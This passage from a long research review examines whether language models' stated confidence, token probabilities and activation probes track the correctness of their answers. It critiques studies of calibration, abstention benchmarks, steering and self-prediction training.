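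| Llama-3-Instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.276 → 0.263 | 0.192 → 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.143 → 0.151 | 0.108 → 0.108 |

Accuracy rose by 2.7 to 13.3 points. Mistral, the wordiest model, gained the most accuracy but fell in informativeness from first to third on TriviaQA and from first to last on Natural Questions. The inverse correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and vanished on Natural Questions (0.00). Cacioli no longer claims an inverse link. He still describes Gemma-2 as the least informative model on both sets, but his corrected figures put Mistral lower on Natural Questions.

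The faulty marks probably made Mistral's confidence look like a better predictor of correctness than it was, as well as lowering its measured accuracy. If a model gives long answers different token probabilities from short ones, and the marker rejects long answers, then confidence will predict the marks even when it doesn't predict whether the answers are correct.

A ranking of only four models is weak evidence, even if each model's score is measured perfectly. There are 24 ways to order four models, and 4 of them give a rank correlation of −0.80 or lower. A result like the one on TriviaQA would therefore occur one time in six if informativeness were unrelated to accuracy. Cacioli collected 224,000 answers, but collecting more answers only makes each model's score more precise and doesn't increase the number of models compared.

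The ranking also depends on the measure and the questions. Cacioli's finding had already reversed direction when he switched from the meta-d′/d′ ratio to the information measure. Gemma-2's informativeness ranges from 0.08 on science and technology to 0.28 on popular culture, a wider spread than that between the four models' overall scores. The corrected marks still contain errors. In a further check on seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the new marker still rejected were right, and this rate varied by a factor of 2.4 between models.

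Comparisons within each model were more reliable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, lowered the accuracy of all four models. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, informativeness varied by less than 0.03 in three of them and by 0.10 in Llama-3-Base. Accuracy can therefore change within a model while discrimination stays much the same. But a higher temperature only makes answers more random, without changing what the model has learned.

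The differences in informativeness also affect which model is more accurate when a user keeps only the most confident half of each model's answers. Llama-3-Instruct's accuracy rises from 58% to 83%, overtaking Gemma-2's, which rises from 63% to 80%.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Comparing two confidence signals on the same answers avoids many of these problems, because the model, questions and grading are the same for both. Kumaran (2026) makes this comparison in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* and also examines what stated confidence measures.

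In Kumaran's experiments, the model first answers a question. In a separate prompt, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right, either on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. In a third prompt, it sees both again and chooses whether to commit to the answer or abstain. An imaginary user receives the answer if the model commits and "I don't know" if it abstains. The first two prompts do not mention this choice. Because the model always answers first, Kumaran can tell whether each withheld answer was right.

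The main experiments used four models that answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered factual questions from SimpleQA, which Kumaran had converted to multiple choice with four options, and science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, which had ten options. Kumaran compared each model's stated confidence with the probability the model gave its chosen option, calibrated by temperature scaling on separate questions.

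| Confidence signal | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

For every model and on both sets of questions, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the labels did. The stated confidence numbers were sometimes almost useless. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave 100 more than 98% of the time, but only about 60% of those answers were right.

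Kumaran's figures also show that a ranking of four models can establish little. They give a rank correlation of +0.80 between accuracy and the AUROC of token probabilities on both sets of questions, whereas Cacioli's correlation is −0.80. The question format may contribute to the difference, since lucky guesses are common only on Kumaran's multiple-choice questions.

The decision–truth gap is the AUROC of stated confidence for predicting whether the model will abstain, minus its AUROC for predicting whether the model's answer is right. The positive gaps mean that stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness. This alone proves little, because if a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some level, its confidence will predict its abstentions perfectly, however poorly it predicts whether its answers are right.

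Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder of the ten-label confidence still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of about 0.65, but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of token probabilities that stated confidence could predict, the remainder still predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

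Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence mainly indicates how ready it is to stand by its answer. On this account, the model chooses an answer using the evidence reflected in its token probabilities, then forms a second internal state that depends more on whether it will commit to the answer than on whether the answer is right. Both the stated confidence and the later decision are based on this state. Kumaran suggests that this may come from training that rewards a suitably cautious manner without tying it closely to correctness, but the experiments do not test this.

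The analysis of remainders does not settle the matter. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict nothing. That is true if the noise enters when the model states its confidence. But the estimate itself may be noisy, and the model may also use it to decide whether to commit to an answer. An overrated answer would then receive high confidence and also reach the user. The remainder would predict whether the model commits to an answer but not whether the answer is correct, as Kumaran found. The results show that confidence and commitment share something unrelated to correctness, which could be a tendency to commit to certain answers or just an overestimate of how likely they are to be right.

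A warning about risk might separate the two explanations. If stated confidence measures readiness to commit, it should fall when a model is told that one kind of error is especially risky, whereas an estimate of correctness should stay the same. Servajean and Servajean found that all three of their models adjusted their answers sensibly after such a warning. Kumaran's experiments do not test whether confidence changes too, because Kumaran always asked for it before mentioning the decision.

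Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered, before it saw the request to commit or abstain. A classifier trained on these activations predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but a similar classifier predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The decision should be easier to predict because the model produces it, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have.

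To test whether this internal state affects the decision, Kumaran used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations. The pattern was the average difference between activations on answers with high and low stated confidence, minus the part it shared with a similar pattern for token probabilities. Kumaran added or subtracted this pattern while Gemma 4 decided whether to commit to its answers on 200 other questions. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 normally abstained only about 15% of the time. Steering with the pattern specific to token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained. A state linked to stated confidence can therefore influence the decision, at least in this model, but the result fits both explanations of what that state represents.

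The decision–truth gap also appeared in four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its thinking mode on four benchmarks, including the difficult Humanity's Last Exam. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of +0.16. But token probabilities lost their advantage over stated confidence, tracking correctness better in only three of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two. A reasoning model's answer is often fixed by the end of its reasoning, so the probability of the final answer reflects little of the earlier uncertainty.

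### Wrong answers and abstentions

Many tests of factual knowledge give the same mark to a wrong answer and to an admission of ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) counts the two separately. Its hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models tested, both at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on only 16% of questions but had a lower hallucination rate, 26%.

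The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table compares the current leaders with those on two of the company's earlier leaderboards. The hallucination rates of the most accurate models are approximate because they are calculated from rounded accuracies and net scores.

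| Most accurate model | Accuracy | Its hallucination rate | Lowest hallucination rate on the same leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon) |

A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, led the earliest of these leaderboards in net score. The last row is not directly comparable with the others because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and revised others in October.

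Some models are better at withholding wrong answers than the most accurate current models. When Claude Fable 5.2 does not get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the second most accurate model, has a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon has a low hallucination rate and is only slightly behind GPT-6.2 Astra in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, so low rates are not limited to weak models. Fable 5.2 still has the highest net score, 67, because it is right so often that it gives wrong answers to only about 12% of all questions.

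A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong if it answered them all. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that it got wrong rather than declined, would be 100%. If it withheld half its answers at random, it would give 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the rate would fall to 29% even though the model could not tell which answers were wrong. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, would also fall, from 20 to 10, so that score is harder to improve by indiscriminate caution. A very small model such as MiniCPM5-1B may reach a hallucination rate of 1% mainly by declining most questions.

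In the 2025 results, about 42% of the answers that Claude 4.5 Haiku gave were right, compared with 44% for GPT-5, leaving aside partly right answers. Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers, but users had no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

Kumaran's design can separate caution from discrimination because it records the answers that models withhold. On SimpleQA, Gemma 3 withheld 75% of its wrong answers and 62% of its right ones, while Qwen 3, without reasoning, withheld 13% and 7%. If withheld wrong answers count as hits and withheld right answers as false alarms, d′ is about 0.37 for both models, so they were equally good at telling which answers to withhold. Gemma 3 withheld a larger share of its wrong answers because it withheld answers more readily overall.

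Other benchmarks show the same difference in caution. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching descriptions for 38.8% of the people, places and other things tested, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of all responses and Gemma in 58.7%. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which includes questions about concepts that do not exist, the models that declined those questions most often also tended to decline more questions about real concepts.

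Some models abstain often, and mostly when they should. *Know2Guess* (2026) mixes answerable questions with questions a model should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of those it should have and only 6% of the answerable ones. However, a model can sometimes identify an unanswerable question from its wording, which is easier than detecting that its own plausible answer is wrong.

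### Differences besides the training target

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of training a model to be right, because the models also differ in size, data, architecture, and how their developers trained them to express doubt or decline questions. Larger models may be better both at answering and at judging their answers, which could produce a positive correlation even if training for accuracy alone did not improve that judgment. The correlation could also be zero despite a real effect if, for example, size improved discrimination but the later training of the most accurate models damaged it.

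Cacioli's comparison of Llama-3-Base with Llama-3-Instruct, a further-trained version of the same model, comes closest to a controlled comparison. On TriviaQA, the Instruct model was 10.6 points more accurate, but its confidence was less informative (0.263 against 0.300). On Natural Questions, its confidence was slightly more informative (0.157 against 0.145). The comparison is not fully controlled because the further training taught the model to follow instructions and hold conversations as well as to answer questions.

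## Probes for correctness inside language models

Kumaran's comparison of a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities suggests that a model can have information about correctness that it does not state. Researchers look beyond these outputs for more of this information by training correctness probes on the model's activations. If a probe predicts correctness much better than the model's own reports do, a developer might be able to improve those reports without teaching the model new facts. But a probe can also succeed for other reasons, such as detecting hard questions, so its score means little without a comparison.

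### How researchers build a probe

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 444 programming tasks. Di Cicco recorded the model's 2,560 activations at one layer as it processed the last token of each task, before it had written any code, and labeled each task by whether the model's first attempt passed the tests. 40% of first attempts passed.

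The probe was a logistic regression on activations compressed into a smaller set of components. It multiplies each component by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a predicted chance of success. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the further a task's activations lie along it, the higher that chance. Di Cicco fitted the probe on 80% of the tasks, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks, because picking the layer that does best on the test tasks would inflate the score. The average AUROC was 0.881.

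Some of the probe's performance could come from superficial features of the tasks. Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore subtracted from every activation the part that length could predict and refitted the probe, which lowered the AUROC only to 0.842. This suggests that length explains little of the result. However, the tasks also came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not test how much of the remaining performance the tiers would explain.

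The point at which researchers record the activations limits what a probe can detect. Suppose a model samples its answers and gets a question right on half its attempts. Its activations at the end of the prompt are the same before a right attempt as before a wrong one, so a probe there can estimate only how often the model succeeds at that question. To tell the right attempts from the wrong ones, researchers must record activations during or after the answer. This resembles the difference between a person's feeling of knowing and their confidence in an answer they have given.

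### Early claims

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced one of the best-known early probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They took true statements, such as that hydrogen has an atomic number of 1, and made false ones by swapping in a random value, such as 34. They then trained a small neural network on a model's activations at the last token of statements from five topics and tested it on a sixth.

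*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and got almost the same results. The probe labelled 83% of statements correctly on average when it used activations from the middle layer of Llama 2 7B. Prompting a model to label the statements itself was only about 54 to 56% accurate.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied answers that models generate instead of ready-made statements. According to Tran's summary in *Not One Belief* (2026), they found that information about correctness is strongest at the tokens of the exact answer, and that a model may encode the right answer while generating a wrong one. The probes transferred poorly from one dataset to another.

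Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found in *Inside-Out* that models often encode more facts than they express. According to David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, in some cases the right answer ranks highest among the candidates inside the model, yet the model systematically fails to output it. This resembles a person who cannot recall a name but can pick it out of a list. These findings are good evidence that accuracy understates what a model has learned, but weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because ranking the right answer highest helps only if that answer is among the candidates.

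### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that a model's stated confidence is poor because the model does not use the information about its accuracy that its activations contain. They studied three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly in their base versions, which have not been further trained to follow instructions.

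They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured the share that were right. They then fitted a linear probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the share of right answers at 0.80, and on test questions the best such probe explained 55% of the variance. A different prompt asked the model to rate its chances of being right without solving the problem. A probe fitted to predict these ratings explained 85% of their variance.

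Miao and Ungar compared the directions of the two probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state, and that it is badly calibrated because it fails to read out knowledge it already has. In their summary they report this separation for all three models, but the figures for it, including those below, all come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

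Nearly perpendicular weights do not prove that two probes use independent information. Suppose two of a model's activations both rise with how familiar a question is, and correlate at 0.9. One probe puts all its weight on the first and another puts all its weight on the second. The cosine between their weights is 0, but their outputs correlate at 0.9. In general, for probes with weights *w* and *v*,

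correlation of outputs = *w*ᵀΣ*v* ÷ √(*w*ᵀΣ*w* × *v*ᵀΣ*v*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together. The cosine leaves Σ out. It is also close to zero for almost any two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions.

Miao and Ungar recognize this problem and report further tests in an appendix. In the most informative one, they found the ten directions in the activations that best predicted accuracy and the ten that best predicted stated confidence, then removed each set in turn. Without the accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its explained variance. Without the confidence directions, a probe for accuracy kept 72 to 96%. The two kinds of information therefore overlap a little, but most of each is separate.

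This separation is not very surprising, because if a model's ratings have little to do with accuracy, neither will the output of a probe that predicts those ratings well. The more important finding is that the same model's activations predict accuracy much better than its ratings do.

### When the model answers and rates together

Miao and Ungar also compared a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating with one that asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations before low ratings from those before high ratings, and did the same for low and high accuracy. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between these two differences rose to +0.26. With the combined prompt, it was negative at every layer and fell to −0.63, so the activations associated with high ratings tended to resemble those associated with low accuracy.

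They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of a hard problem for engagement with it. The evidence does not fully support that name. The combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either a rating or a solution. The reversal must come from the instruction to solve the problem or from what the model computes in preparation, not from written reasoning. The figures of +0.26 and −0.63 also cannot be compared with the 0.04, because they compare differences between averages, while the 0.04 compares probe weights. In another model, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found an angle of 63 degrees between a probe's direction and the difference of averages for the same two groups of answers.

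### Steering by confidence and by correctness

Miao and Ungar added the direction for stated confidence to the model's activations while it gave its rating, to show that the direction affects what the model says. Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on mathematics problems was 45% without steering, 18% with strong steering in one direction, and 86% with strong steering in the other.

They then used the accuracy probe to correct the ratings. For each question, the probe estimated the model's chance of success, and they chose the steering strength that would move the average rating to that estimate. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

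This improves what the model tells the user, but the model has not learned to judge its own answers, because the probe supplies the estimate and the steering makes the model state it. A developer could give the user the same information by displaying the probe's estimate beside the answer. Miao and Ungar also report no measure of discrimination.

The correction steers the model only while it rates its confidence, in a separate run from the one that produces the answer. When Miao and Ungar steered confidence while the model was also solving the problem, accuracy fell, and larger changes in confidence made it fall further. They give no figures for the loss.

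A related method seems to show the opposite. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) improved both accuracy and calibration on multiple-choice questions by what they also call steering. CORAL runs the model once with each answer option and records the activations. A probe uses them to predict the error in each option's probability, which is 1 minus the probability if the option is right and 0 minus the probability if it is wrong. CORAL then adds the predicted errors to the model's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1.

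Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the probe predicts errors of −0.20, +0.25 and −0.05. Adding these errors gives corrected probabilities of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15, so the second option becomes the answer. The table gives accuracy before and after the correction for three 7-billion-parameter models.

| Questions | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
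| MMLU | 61.3% → 64.2% | 73.2% → 74.2% | 50.8% → 54.0% |
| RACE | 61.4% → 74.9% | 58.4% → 71.0% | 55.7% → 73.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% → 74.4% | 84.7% → 85.0% | 70.5% → 72.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9% → 73.5% | 64.3% → 74.4% | 54.2% → 63.8% |
| Math-MC | 44.9% → 45.7% | 56.8% → 58.0% | 40.0% → 43.7% |

Calibration error usually fell too, for example from 18.5 to 3.3 points for Mistral on MMLU. The probes were not trained on questions from ARC-Challenge or Math-MC, so what they learned elsewhere was useful on new questions.

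The two results do not conflict, because the interventions differ. Miao and Ungar shifted the model's activations along a direction that carries almost no information about correctness, which could disrupt the calculation in progress. CORAL leaves the activations unchanged and combines the model's final probabilities with the output of a classifier trained on at least 8,000 marked questions. The classifier evaluates every option, so it can favor a better answer as well as lower confidence in the chosen one. CORAL is therefore evidence that activations contain usable information about which option is right, but it does not separate self-knowledge from accuracy, because it trains a better way of answering.

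Kazei ran the missing experiment on a small scale, pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activations along the direction of a correctness probe. The push changed a few borderline answers, about equally in both directions, but did not add knowledge. Kazei's explanation is that a right answer needs a specific fact, which no single direction can supply.

### Question difficulty and familiarity

A probe that predicts success before the model answers must, in some sense, measure how hard the question is for that model. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe does this by definition, since its label is the share of the model's attempts that are right. The important question is whether the probe detects anything specific to that model or only difficulty that any reader of the question could recognize.

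David's experiment shows how much of a probe's performance general difficulty can explain. Qwen3-8B worked through 1,500 mathematics problems, half from the two easiest levels of a collection and half from the two hardest. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the final answer would be right, while a combination of next-token uncertainty and length reached at most 0.59. David takes this as a sign that the model estimates its chance of success almost immediately.

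That baseline is too easy to beat. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a label that gave only "easy" or "hard" would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC was also 0.77 within the easy group, and 0.72 within the hard group. Both figures are well above chance, but each group mixes two levels of difficulty, so the probe may still have been partly detecting difficulty. David also limited every solution to 512 tokens, and more than a third reached that limit, so the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would be cut off.

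Kazei used stricter baselines, trained only on the text of the question, its length and similar features, its subject, and how difficult a person would expect it to be. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training. Kazei included the obscure facts because without them a probe could score well by detecting whether a question mentions a recent year. On Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness probe beat the best baseline by at most three percentage points of accuracy, which is within the variation between test sets. On the obscure questions alone, it did worse than the baseline.

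In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the probe beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of factual questions, and most of what it had learned on one set carried over to others. Size does not seem to explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model gained little over the smaller one. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, while the reports on the other two models describe nothing similar. This suggests that training can put such a signal into a model's activations, but the models differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

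Researchers can remove the effect of question difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Servedio and colleagues came close to this by asking two models each trivia question ten times and keeping only questions that a model got right about half the time. The probes they trained and tested on these answers correctly labelled at most about 59% of them as right or wrong on average, compared with about 50% for guessing.

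The models were old and the probe was simple, so better models and probes might do better. Servedio and colleagues also found that part of the original 83% depended on implausible false statements, such as one about zebras flying. When they replaced these with false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones, accuracy was about 74%, or 77% if they also trained the probe on the new statements. That drop is much smaller than the drop to 59%. Detecting a false statement, or a question that is too hard, therefore appears to be much easier than detecting a model's own plausible mistake.

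### The model's own judgement

A model's judgement of its own answer is usually correct, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers could learn to detect that judgement instead of correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this on cases where the judgement was wrong. Four models answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer to each question, recorded the activations at the end of each answer, and then asked the same model in a separate prompt whether the answer was correct. The critical cases were right answers that the model confidently judged wrong and wrong answers that it confidently judged right.

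Lu fitted a direction on one subject, using only the labels "right" and "wrong", and applied it to the critical cases in the other. The direction scored the wrong answer the model endorsed above the right answer it rejected in 57 to 87% of pairs, depending on the model and the subject. When Lu separated the model's judgement from actual correctness, a direction for judgement transferred between subjects in all eight tests, while a direction for correctness did worse than chance in all eight. Question difficulty cannot explain this, because each question contributed one right and one wrong answer.

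The result is evidence against a second, better signal of correctness that the model has but ignores, because such a signal would have ranked Lu's critical cases correctly. The activations could still contain some information about correctness. Suppose a model judges whether an answer is right from a real but imperfect clue. Its judgement is then wrong exactly where the clue is misleading, so a probe that detected the same clue would fail on every critical case, even if the clue were right nine times in ten overall.

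This is hard to reconcile with Miao and Ungar's view that models' activations indicate when they are likely to be wrong but their stated confidence does not. The findings may differ because the two studies used different kinds of report. Miao and Ungar mostly studied base models, which gave a numerical confidence rating before attempting the question. Lu studied models further trained to follow instructions, which judged a finished answer with a yes or no. The yes-or-no judgement may already capture most of the information in the activations, while the numerical rating captures hardly any. Lu adds that the judgement might reflect commitment to an answer more than an assessment of it, the same ambiguity that Kumaran found in stated confidence.

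Tran found another case in which a probe's score did not track correctness. After fitting a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, Tran asked the model to answer again and applied the probe to the new answers. The score rose for nearly all the answers that were wrong both times. It also rose when a user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. Tran concludes that the score tracks whichever answer the model settles on. On questions the probe had not seen, the pattern held for this model but not for four others. The result is therefore more a warning about reusing a probe in a new setting than a general finding.

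A probe may detect only the words a model is about to write. Kazei trained one to distinguish questions that Qwen3-1.7B was about to decline from questions it was about to answer wrongly, and it beat the best text baseline by 7.4 points. The tokens most closely associated with the probe's direction were all forms of "as", because the model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff". The direction controls how a reply begins rather than what the model knows. Pushing the model strongly along it made 97% of the wrong answers begin like a refusal, but only 30% became refusals. Writing the opening word for the model had about the same effect, and pushing in the opposite direction left nearly all right answers intact.

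### What activations add to the outputs

Even a probe that detects real evidence of correctness may only repeat what a model's outputs already reveal. To measure this overlap, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built the best predictor of correctness they could without activations. It combined the answer's text, length and format, the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers and the question's text. They then added a probe's score and measured how much the predictor's AUROC rose.

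They used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to give the catalogue identifier for a type of attack or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The other was a multiple-choice test.

| Task and model | Outputs only | Activations only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
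| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

On the identifier task, a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 added almost nothing to the output-based predictor, so reporting only the AUROC would have made the activations look far more valuable than they were. The gain from activations also depends on how much of the model's output that predictor uses. Llama often explained its multiple-choice answers, and when Li and colleagues let the predictor use these explanations, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387.

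The gains on identifiers were tiny partly because there was little room for improvement. Activations closed about 14% of the gap to a perfect score on identifiers for both models. On multiple choice they closed a similar share, 16% for Qwen and, with the explanations included, 17% for Llama. Activations may be more useful in practice than the gains suggest, because a probe needs only one run of the model, while repeated answers need many. On multiple choice, the probe alone did better than all the output-based signals combined.

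Li and colleagues' predictor had access to the question and the model's answers but not to the model's activations, much like the observers who watched people try to recall facts in the experiment by Jameson, Nelson and colleagues. A stronger comparison would use a second language model, whose activations may also contain a lot of information about how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's do.

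Agreement between models makes such an advantage hard to see. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 90 of 100 questions. A probe that predicted the second model's results perfectly would also be right about the first model on 90 questions, without any access to it. Private information about the first model could improve predictions only on the other ten. According to Lu's brief summary, Ashuach and colleagues found that disagreements between models can reveal private information, but only in some subject areas. Where it exists, it is the closest counterpart in language models to people's advantage over their observers, although the probe has the advantage and the model's own reports may not.

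## Training a model to predict its own accuracy

An experimenter can use a correctness probe to estimate whether a model is right. The model can produce this estimate itself only if someone trains it to predict its own accuracy. Researchers have done this in three ways.

Some researchers freeze the model and fit a predictor to its activations, much as they would fit a probe, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Others add new weights that they switch on only for confidence ratings, so the model still gives its original answers when those weights are off. Still others retrain the model's existing weights and use them both to answer and to rate the answers. Only this third design can test whether learning to judge answers interferes with giving them.

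### Learning which questions it can answer

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. For each trivia question, the model sampled 30 answers. If 20 of them were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". A value head, an extra output attached to the model, turned the activations at the end of the question into the probability of "I know". Training adjusted the head and the whole model to improve the logarithmic score of these predictions. For a question with 20 right answers out of 30, a prediction of 67% gets the best score.

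Using the logarithmic score as a reward can encourage a model to answer badly. That isn't a problem here because the researchers collected and marked the answers before training began.

The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's predictions for telling questions it usually got right from the rest.

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
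| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia, the model could partly predict its accuracy on other tasks. It was better at ranking questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly than at estimating the probabilities, which it mostly set too low. On arithmetic, its AUROC was excellent but its Brier score was 0.194, which improved to 0.042 when the training included arithmetic.

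The predictions also depended on the text the model was given. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the prediction to 78%, although the training had included no such articles. Hints for mathematical problems also raised the predictions, but hints that led to a wrong answer raised them somewhat too.

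A model could do all this by learning which questions are hard for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested that explanation with two models of the same size and architecture that had been trained on different text. On the trivia questions that only one of the two got right, each model's average prediction was higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right (46% against 41% for one model, 48% against 41% for the other). The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's results. The second model predicted its own results better than the first model did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two predicted the first model's results equally well (both 0.863). So the models had learned a little that was specific to themselves, but most of what they had learned would have predicted a similar model's results equally well.

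The training changed the whole network, but the model was predicting the accuracy of answers it had given before the training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to predict its accuracy, but not whether it still answers questions as well after learning to do so.

### Learning from a later estimate

A model can predict whether it will be right without writing an answer, but this prediction is usually less accurate than a judgement made after answering. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tried to narrow this gap without retraining the models. Distillation means training one predictor to imitate another. Kale first trained a probe on the activations of five open models after they had answered, using the answer key as the target. A second predictor used only the activations from before the answer and was trained to match the first probe's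 estimate instead of the answer key. The table compares the second predictor's AUROC with those of ordinary probes.

| Questions | Before the answer | Before the answer, distilled | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, distillation closed more than half of the gap in every subject, although Kale puts the recovery in mathematics at only 32%. The distilled predictor uses the same activations as the ordinary probe, so it has no extra information about the question. Its advantage probably comes from its training targets. An answer key marks each answer only "right" or "wrong", even when the model barely got it right, while a target of 55% or 95% also indicates how close the result was.

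Kale reports that the distilled predictor beats a directly trained one even when each is trained on only 25 examples. That comparison favors distillation, because the probe that supplied the targets was trained on the full set of about a thousand marked answers. The distilled predictors generalized to new question sets in the same subject, but much less well to other subjects.

A developer can also use a probe's estimates to retrain the model itself. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a method for reasoning models that replaces the confidence a model stated with a probe's score, then trains the model on the result. The model then gives the estimate in its own output, so the experimenter doesn't have to read it from a probe.

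### Two signals behind one prediction

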